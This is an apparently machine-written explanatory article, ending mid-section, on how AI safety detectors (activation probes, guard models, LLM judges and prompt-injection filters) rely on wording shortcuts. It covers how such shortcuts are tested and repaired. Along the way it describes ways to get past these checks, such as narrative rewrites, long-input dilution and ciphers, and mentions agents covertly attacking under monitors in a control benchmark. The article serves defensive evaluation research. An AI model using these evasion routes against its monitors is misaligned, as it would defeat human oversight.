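# Surface-form shortcuts in safety detectors and how to test whether a detector tracks meaning

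## What safety detectors are and what it means to rely on wording

A safety detector is any automatic method that labels or ranks text, or a language model's internal state, for a property that matters to safety. The property might be that a request seeks help with a crime, that a web page hides instructions aimed at an AI agent, or that a model's answer is a lie. Companies that run large language models (LLMs) use detectors to block requests and supervise agents, and researchers use them to score models on safety benchmarks. People usually trust a detector based on its score on a labelled test set. The harmful and harmless texts in these sets tend to differ in wording, layout and origin as well as in meaning, so a detector can score well using wording alone. It will then miss harmful requests that are worded unfamiliarly and flag harmless ones that share wording with the harmful examples.

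### Kinds of detector

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text, to score a property of interest. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, defines as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind has added probes for detecting cyber misuse to its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

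A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts, responses or agent actions. Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 3, for example, take a prompt or a response and output "safe" or "unsafe", along with any content categories the text violates, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that does similar work without special training, using a prompt that tells it what to assess. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines judges that take a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, and output a verdict of safe or unsafe.

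A prompt-attack filter takes text on its way into a model and outputs a label or score for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model processes, and jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safety training. Training data attribution takes a behaviour that a model has already shown and ranks training examples by their estimated contribution to it. The ranking does not classify anything as safe or unsafe, but developers can use it to look for bad data, and it can depend on shared words as easily as a safety verdict can.

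### Surface form, meaning and shortcuts

Surface form is how a text expresses something: its words, phrasing, layout, length, language and style. One request can take many surface forms, and the same words can appear in opposite requests. Semantic tracking, the property one wants in a detector, means that its verdict changes when the relevant meaning changes and stays the same when only the surface form does. A surface-form shortcut is a feature of wording or layout that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects the other names for shortcuts, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people watching.

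Shortcuts are sometimes hard to distinguish from legitimate evidence. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) discusses a tag that marks text as coming from an outside source. An agent has good reason to be careful with such text, so a guard can reasonably give the tag some weight. But a guard that blocks every action in a session where the tag appears is wrongly treating the tag as proof that those actions are unsafe.

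Shortcuts arise because training favors whatever lowers the loss. For most classifiers the loss is cross-entropy, which is the average, over the training texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. Suppose half the training texts are harmful, and a certain phrase occurs in 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. A detector with no information assigns 0.5 to every text and has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A detector that checks only for the phrase, and outputs 0.99 if it is present and 0.01 if it is not, has a loss of about 0.056, which is 92% lower. Learning about harm itself can then reduce only the remaining loss, most of which comes from the few texts where phrase and label disagree. If the phrase matched the label perfectly, the detector could bring the loss close to zero without learning anything about harm.

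*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives two more reasons why networks rely on easy cues. Training with cross-entropy tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is biased towards simple functions. The paper also argues that a bigger dataset does not help much, because more data of the same kind contains the same pattern.

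Safety data contain many such patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examines the training set of WildGuard, a guard model whose training relied on synthetic examples. Safe prompts in that set are typically questions, and harmful ones are typically commands. Items characteristic of the safe class, such as the question mark, "What" and "How", make up on average 33.0% of a safe training prompt and 9.6% of a harmful one. In XSTest, a separate benchmark, the pattern is slightly reversed, with the same items making up 29.4% of the safe prompts and 36.2% of the harmful ones. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives a similar account of training meant to harden agents against attacks. When trigger words or position in the text correlate with the attack label, the model learns those cues, then misses attacks that lack them and refuses harmless content.

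### What the usual scores measure

Most detectors output a number and flag an item when that number is above a threshold the operator picks. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. In one of the datasets that Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited, all 352 unsafe agent steps contain the outside-source tag, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tag therefore has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 37%.

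Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate and never lowers either, so neither number is very informative alone. Single-number summaries can hide this problem. F1, for example, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe. In another of the audited datasets, 525 of 731 steps are unsafe, so a rule that flags everything reaches an F1 of 0.836, which looks good even though the rule doesn't distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones.

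AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, safe items tend to score above unsafe ones. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to under 0.10 after lexical cues were removed. For a detector with only two possible outputs, AUROC equals half of (1 + recall − false-positive rate), which is about 0.82 for the tag rule.

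All these scores depend only on the detector's outputs and the labels. Suppose every unsafe item in a test set contains a certain phrase and no safe item does. A detector that looks for the phrase and a detector that tracks meaning will give the same verdict on every item, so their recall, false-positive rate and F1 will be the same. Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test part inherits whatever patterns the training part has.

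Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned location. The paper also describes a real pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia from that hospital's rate. Only out-of-distribution data, drawn from a different source or style than the training data, could expose either failure.

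The opposite mistake is to conclude that a detector uses a cue because the cue predicts the labels. In LinuxArena, a benchmark for keeping control of agents in live software environments, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the average length of an agent's shell commands separates attacks from honest work with an AUROC of 0.910 (the attacks use shorter commands). But among runs of similar length, the suspicion scores from the benchmark's Claude monitor still reached 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so the monitor was probably doing more than measuring length. A predictive cue makes a shortcut possible, and the direct way to find out whether a detector uses it is to change the text and see whether the verdict changes.

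### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

An invariance test changes a text's wording, keeps its meaning, and checks that the detector's verdict stays the same. A sensitivity test changes the meaning, keeps the wording as close as possible, and checks that the verdict changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) defines the invariance condition for a guard model G, a response a₀ and its paraphrases aᵢ as label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every i. Checking this condition doesn't require knowing the correct label, so invariance tests are easy to run. But a detector can pass them without tracking meaning, for example by outputting "safe" for every input.

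Pinneri and Louizos saw a mild form of this problem in practice when one of their training methods made guard models more consistent partly by pushing every score towards "safe". *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that produces the same generic text for every dilemma is perfectly invariant but has no moral sensitivity. Weng and colleagues call for a "two-sided test" of LLM judges because a judge that ignores the policy will pass a test that only rewords the policy but fail one that makes it stricter or more lenient.

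Sensitivity tests usually use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one small respect and have opposite correct labels. A test might contain 200 pairs, or 400 texts, built around a word such as "poison". One text in each pair asks how to keep the substance away from a child, and the other asks how to use it on someone. A detector that flags every text containing the word gets all 200 harmful texts right and all 200 harmless ones wrong, so it scores 50% on individual texts but gets no pair fully right. The same detector would score 100% on an ordinary test set where every harmful text contains the word and the harmless texts are recipes and homework questions without it. The table compares this detector with three other rules, and the last column assumes that all 400 texts have been paraphrased to remove the word.

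| Rule | Ordinary test set: items right | 200 pairs: items right | 200 pairs: whole pairs right | Verdicts unchanged by the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the keyword | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Always output "safe" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Guess at random | 50% | about 50% | about 50 | about 50% |
| Track meaning | 100% | 100% | 200 | 100% |

The keyword rule, the constant rule and the random guess score the same on the pairs when each item is counted separately. When each pair is counted as a unit, the first two do worse than guessing because they always give both members the same verdict. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced this stricter count as "contrast consistency", which gives a model credit for a group of near-identical texts only if it labels every member correctly. The keyword rule fails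 in the last column only because the paraphrase happens to drop the keyword. It would have passed if the paraphrase had kept the keyword, so an invariance test can reveal only shortcuts that its edits disrupt.

Sensitivity tests have a similar weakness. If the edit that turns a harmless text into a harmful one always inserts the same word, a detector that responds only to that word will pass. Controlling for one cue may also leave another in place. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes an experiment with this problem, in which two vision-language models were given each of 198 photographs once with a harmful request and once with a benign one. A probe that gets only the image must therefore score 0.5. But a probe that got the request with a blank grey picture exceeded 0.93 on both models, so the pairs could not show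 whether a detector combines the request with the scene. Removing every pair that contained a word from an 80-word hazard list made little difference.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that such tests have only negative predictive power. A test can show that a detector departs from the correct rule near the tested example, but passing it rules out only that particular failure.

### Where the tests came from

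Researchers on ordinary text classification worked most of this out before anyone applied it to LLM safety. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) borrowed a criterion from the study of causation, under which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Crowd workers were paid to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite sentiment, changing nothing unnecessary. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. It had been using words like "horror" and "romantic", which could appear in reviews of either sentiment. Training on originals and rewrites together raised its accuracy to 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewrites. BERT, a pretrained language model, fell much less when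 trained on originals alone, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on rewrites. BERT could also learn to tell rewritten reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the rewriting had introduced surface patterns of its own.

In a 2020 essay, Geirhos and colleagues gathered cases from vision, language and game-playing under the name "shortcut learning". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method whose test types come from software engineering. They include invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the output unchanged; "directional expectation" tests, in which an edit should move the output in a known way; and sets of simple examples, each set targeting one ability. The sentiment results show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still fail on a particular kind of sentence. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the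 standard benchmark. On sentences that raise a negative expectation and withdraw it at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"), BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time.

Hate-speech detection was the first safety task to get a full suite of this sort. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* by interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate and writing 29 functional tests, which contain 3,728 short texts. Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that use the same vocabulary, such as a sentence denying that a group deserves harm or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages.

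Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 3.8% of the negated sentences, which contain a hateful phrase but reject it. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, correctly labelled 96.2% of the negated sentences and had the best overall score on the harmless contrasts, but it recognised only 9.0% of the hateful texts because it labelled nearly everything as harmless.

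## Probes for harmful requests: tests with word counts and harmless substitutes

A probe for harmful requests is a linear classifier applied to a language model's activations. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt because each token's vector can draw on all earlier tokens. To build the probe, a researcher runs malicious and benign prompts through the model, keeps the last token's vector from one layer for each prompt, and fits the classifier to these vectors and their labels. The classifier scores a new prompt as w · x + b, where x is the prompt's vector, w contains one learned weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. It classifies the prompt as malicious if the score is above zero. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough to train the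 probe, and the model itself does not change.

The harmful prompts usually come from one published dataset and the harmless ones from another, so anything that distinguishes the datasets also predicts the label. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on 300 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 300 from Alpaca, a set of everyday ones. It warns that the probes may have exploited "source, topic, or phrasing".

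### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what probes of this kind learn. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes, applied to the last token's vector from the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts.

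The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca plus one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy equals recall. The third, Dolly, contains only benign prompts, so accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate. The table gives the range across the seven models.

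| Malicious training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly (benign): flagged | HarmBench: flagged | AdvBench: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probe with 0.0% recall, the one for Gemma 3 27B, flagged 10.2% of Dolly, so it was more likely to flag a harmless prompt than a harmful one. That makes it worse than chance, which zero recall alone would not show, since a detector that calls everything benign also has a recall of zero. The same is true on HarmBench for six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions. A probe that had only failed to learn about harm should flag both kinds of prompt about equally often, so these probes must have learned some feature that HarmBench prompts share with the benign training set.

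Sentence form is a plausible shortcut here. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe that relied on sentence form would therefore learn to label questions malicious and commands benign, the reverse of the pattern in WildGuard's training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands, so the probe would label most of their prompts benign. The cue would also be very easy to learn, because the last token of a question is usually the question mark. Probes on the first layer, where the last token's vector contains little information about the rest of the prompt, still got 94.2% to 97.9% right on familiar data.

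Sentence form can't explain everything, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes flagged at most 21% of it. The probes may have flagged questions only when some other cue was present. Wang and colleagues do not report how many prompts in each dataset are questions, so this is a conjecture, but counting question marks would be an easy way to check it.

The collapse also seems to depend on the training data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist of instructions. He first removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts typically don't, and this difference alone separates the two sets almost perfectly. The test data combined unused prompts from both sets with HarmBench, JailbreakBench (another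 malicious set) and harmless prompts that sound harmful. On 12 small models, the best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Llorente-Saguer took the maximum of each activation over all tokens instead of using the last token. Harmful vocabulary could also explain some of the probes' success.

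### What a word-count baseline can prove

Wang and colleagues also trained a much simpler detector, a naive Bayes classifier on n-grams. It counts how often each word or run of two or three words occurs in malicious and benign prompts, and treats every occurrence as a separate piece of evidence. On familiar data its accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. The researchers took this as a sign that probes may rely on similar surface patterns.

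Equal scores are weak evidence that a probe relies on word counts. When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. A naive Bayes classifier can come close to that accuracy, but that does not mean the models were counting words. The baseline does show that these datasets are too easy to test whether a probe tracks meaning. A more informative comparison would use prompts whose words do not give away the label.

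### Harmless content in the same sentence frame

In the paper's strongest experiment, a sensitivity test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. They ran these "cleaned" prompts through probes trained on the original malicious prompts and either Alpaca or Dolly. Accuracy was between 8% and 37% across three models and four malicious datasets.

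All the cleaned prompts are supposed to be harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe wrongly called 92% of them malicious. These errors are false alarms rather than missed attacks, because the probes still flagged prompts after the harmful content had been removed. Accuracy on cleaned prompts was still only about 23% to 30% when logistic regression or a small neural network replaced the support vector machine.

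To test whether the sentence frame was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The next table shows these results as the share of prompts flagged, for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set.

| Content | Original frame: flagged | Paraphrased: flagged |
|---|---|---|
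| Harmful | Nearly all | Not reported |
| Harmless | 63.5–79.4% | 0–17.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of a request. The results do show that wording can change how the probes classify harmless text. But the paraphrases may also have moved the prompts closer to the benign training set. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions, so text rewritten by GPT-4o might resemble them in style. The missing test on paraphrased harmful prompts would help here. If the probes still flagged those prompts, they would be using content as well as phrasing. If they classified them as benign, the recovery on harmless prompts would mean only that the probes classify paraphrased text as benign.

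The cleaned prompts may also be flawed. GPT-4o was told to make harmless replacements but also to keep "the original structure and meaning", which is contradictory, and to favour words that look or sound like the originals. The paper reports no check that the resulting prompts were harmless and made sense, so some of the "false positives" might be prompts that were still harmful or simply odd. This is unlikely to explain most of a false-positive rate of 63% to 92%, but the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that the rate is high.

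### Alarming words in harmless questions

Trigger words are the other shortcut that Wang and colleagues describe, and their evidence comes from a benchmark originally meant for chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a figure of speech or a word with an innocent second meaning, and others ask about violence in a video game, a historical event or the private details of a fictional character. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues made minimal edits to these, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", to produce 200 unsafe prompts, some of which serve as the contrast for two safe ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

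Wang and colleagues tested only the safe prompts from XSTest and found false-positive rates of 40% to 80%, which are too high for a usable filter. But trigger words may not have been the cause, because Röttger and colleagues wrote every XSTest prompt as a question. A probe that had learned to associate questions with malice would flag many of them whatever words they contained. Testing the unsafe prompts as well would have helped, since they are also questions and contain the same alarming words. Without them, one can't tell a probe that flags 60% of safe prompts and 95% of unsafe ones from a probe that flags 60% of both.

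Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained his probes on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe contrasts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The probes' mean AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models, which have had no chat training. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. So the probes used information that simple counts of words or characters don't provide.

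Much of that advantage disappeared on another benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. The probes' AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the problem was specific to harmless prompts that sound harmful.

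Tsatsos also found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. A similar shift in scores might explain some of the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported, because they used a fixed threshold. Some of their probes might have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones within the new datasets and still given nearly all the prompts scores below zero.

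### A reversed ranking, and training on pairs

*The Illusion of Intent*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, tests probes by deleting highly predictive words instead of replacing them. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The paper, whose title calls the probes "sophisticated keyword counters", interprets this drop as showing that they rely on surface features.

The drop shows that the words mattered, but an AUROC so far below 0.5 means that the probes ranked the two classes in reverse order. They still separated the classes very well, since multiplying every score by −1 would give an AUROC above 0.90.

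A linear classifier gives every input a score, even inputs unlike anything in its training data. If deleting words makes the malicious prompts shorter, vaguer or ungrammatical in a consistent way, and the classifier scores those traits as benign, the malicious prompts will all score below the benign ones. The deletion would then have added a new surface cue as well as removing an old one. Deleting the same number of unimportant words from the same prompts would be a useful control.

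The workshop paper's second test uses malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and standard probes did poorly on these too. The paper proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains probes on such pairs so that the shared words no longer predict the label. In a small pilot study, this training substantially improved results on same-vocabulary pairs. The training and test prompts were constructed in the same way, so the pilot is only weak evidence that the method would help with ordinary requests.

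*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale. Its six datasets cover false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmful instructions hidden in data. In every pair, only the passage that decides the label changes, and related prompts always stay together in either the training data or the test data. A probe therefore cannot succeed by recognising a topic or a jailbreak template, because both labels occur with each.

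Another repair uses the finding that language models classify these prompts well when asked. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity appended a short instruction to classify the input and took the probe's activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on datasets left out of training. In two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

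### Probes in production

*False Sense of Security* trained its probes on two public datasets with a few hundred prompts each. One could reasonably reply that a company can collect much broader data, including harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and that many shortcuts will then stop working.

Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse are a good test of this reply. Kramár and colleagues trained them on attacks labelled by security experts, ordinary user traffic, multi-turn conversations and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how a past breach worked. The test sets contained new prompts of these kinds, along with long inputs, known jailbreaks and automatically rewritten attacks, none of which were in the training data.

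The probe the researchers selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of the short hard negatives. The 6.7% is far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, although the prompts and the domain are different. The training data also contained hard negatives, so this result doesn't show how often the probe would flag harmless requests that resemble attacks in some new way.

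Changes of form still caused large errors. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 42.5% after Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked them into narratives. An automatic check confirmed that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, also did worse on the rewritten attacks. Its miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the prompts and not from probing. Input length also mattered. A plain linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long inputs. The selected probe, which takes the highest score from short windows of tokens, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, although it was trained without long examples.

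In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built linear probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes score the model's answer along with the request, using activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by people whose attempts were not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

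This result is impressive as a defence, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe tracks meaning. Nearly all the attacks concern dangerous science, and most WildChat conversations do not, so a probe that only detected scientific topics might do well on both. Harmless scientific requests are a better test, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged more of them than the separate classifiers did. In the production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe was a first stage that sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. That classifier contributed to the final decision, so a false alarm from the probe did not by itself block a conversation.

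He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including Anthropic co-authors, report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that earlier probes still raised false alarms over technical terms, even though their training data included many harmless conversations about science. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which gives most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of text, so a few terms can determine the result. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it improved recall by 35.55% over strong earlier probes.

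The same study contains some of the best evidence that probes can respond to more than the visible text. The researchers tested their probes on harmful requests written in ciphers. When the language model could not decipher the text, AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, AUROC rose to as much as 0.989, even though they did not retrain the probe. The probe must therefore have been using what the model had decoded rather than the enciphered characters. Decoded content can still include keywords, however. Even the improved probe from He and colleagues did worse on long, harmless conversations between professionals full of technical terms.

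## Prompt-attack filters that learn the source dataset

A prompt-attack filter has to catch several kinds of attack, including jailbreaks that users type, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Each public dataset usually covers only one or two of these, so developers combine many. Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a filter, like the probes for harmful requests, can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. It might learn to label text formatted like Enron company emails as safe and text resembling a password-guessing game as an attack.

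In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of Zenity measured how much this can inflate test scores. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly identical in design. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

A filter that identified only each prompt's source dataset, and used the malicious share of that dataset as its score, would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.97. These figures follow from the sizes of these datasets and their shares of malicious prompts.

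### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin trained probes much like those for plainly harmful requests, using logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the user's message. The usual way to test such a probe is five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the prompts by source instead:

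1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each dataset, then pool all the scores and compute the AUROC.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. The gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points across four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Results for single datasets varied much more. Accuracy on one mixed dataset, jayavibhav, was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from it and 69.1% when it had not. On another, SafeGuard, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, without having trained on it, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

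Part of the gap may come from the pooling. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a probe could rank the prompts within its dataset fairly well and still lower the pooled AUROC.

More importantly, a drop in performance on new data shows only that the filter transfers poorly. Even a filter that had learned only real signs of attack could do worse if the held-out dataset contained a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, or if its creators defined an attack differently. Single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap, because it was still 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, where knowing the source doesn't determine the label.

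### The retention score

Fomin looked for shortcuts by examining the probe's coefficients. This is hard with raw activations because each value can reflect many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into a much larger set of learned features, which people can often interpret as concepts. Only a few features are active at once. The Llama SAE has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token.

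A probe trained on these features gives each feature j a coefficient w_j. Let w_j(−i) be the coefficient the same feature gets when dataset i is left out of training. The retention score is the lowest ratio between the two:

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

A score near 1 means that the coefficient hardly depends on any one dataset. A score near 0 means that removing one of the datasets shrinks the coefficient to almost nothing or flips its sign (the calculation sets negative ratios to 0). The table shows an example with two invented features and three datasets, where dataset C consists of malicious emails.

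| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text telling the model to drop its task | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| An email subject line | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.10 |

The subject line looked like a sign of attack only because dataset C was in the training data.

Fomin applied the score to the 50 features with the largest coefficients and counted those at 0.5 or below as shortcuts, which made up 28% for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look like good evidence of an attack.

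The retention score can be too low or too high. A real sign of an attack gets a low score if it occurs in only one dataset, because removing that dataset removes all the evidence for it. A cue that appears in every dataset gets a high score even if it is just a word that attackers happen to use often.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance. Unlike the fall in AUROC alone, the coefficients are evidence that the probe relies on particular datasets, but they don't show how much of the fall that reliance explains.

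Another experiment tested whether a prompt's SAE features contain the information needed for such shortcuts. A classifier trained on these features to name the prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Some of this accuracy would be expected with any model that understands text, since the datasets differ in subject and purpose as well as style.

### Repairs and adjusted explanations

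Fomin tried seven repairs. One was adversarial training, which adds a second classifier to predict the source dataset and trains the filter's representation so that this classifier fails. Another was subspace projection, which finds the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removes them. Three gave different weights to datasets or attack categories, one balanced the classes, and one set Gemma's shortcut features to zero. The repairs changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap.

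Subspace projection did worst, raising accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, by 21.4 points but lowering it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. This is plausible because the format of a tool's output can reveal both that a prompt comes from InjecAgent and that it contains text from an untrusted source.

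The retention score is more useful for explaining verdicts. A common explanation ranks features by z_j × w_j, where z_j is how active the feature is on the prompt. Fomin also multiplies this by r_j. If the email feature in the table has an activity of 3 and the drop-your-task feature has 1.5, their ordinary contributions are 4.5 and 3.0, so the explanation would list the email format first. Multiplying by r_j changes the contributions to 0.45 and 2.7, which reverses the order but doesn't change the filter's verdict.

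The weighting changed which features ranked in the top 20 for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had a mean retention of 0.265, and their replacements had a mean of 0.990, but that is close to what the formula guarantees. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

### Position and topic in fine-tuned defences

Some defences train the language model itself instead of adding a filter. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and ignore instructions in another field reserved for data. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with these defences for three shortcuts: position in the prompt, trigger words and topic.

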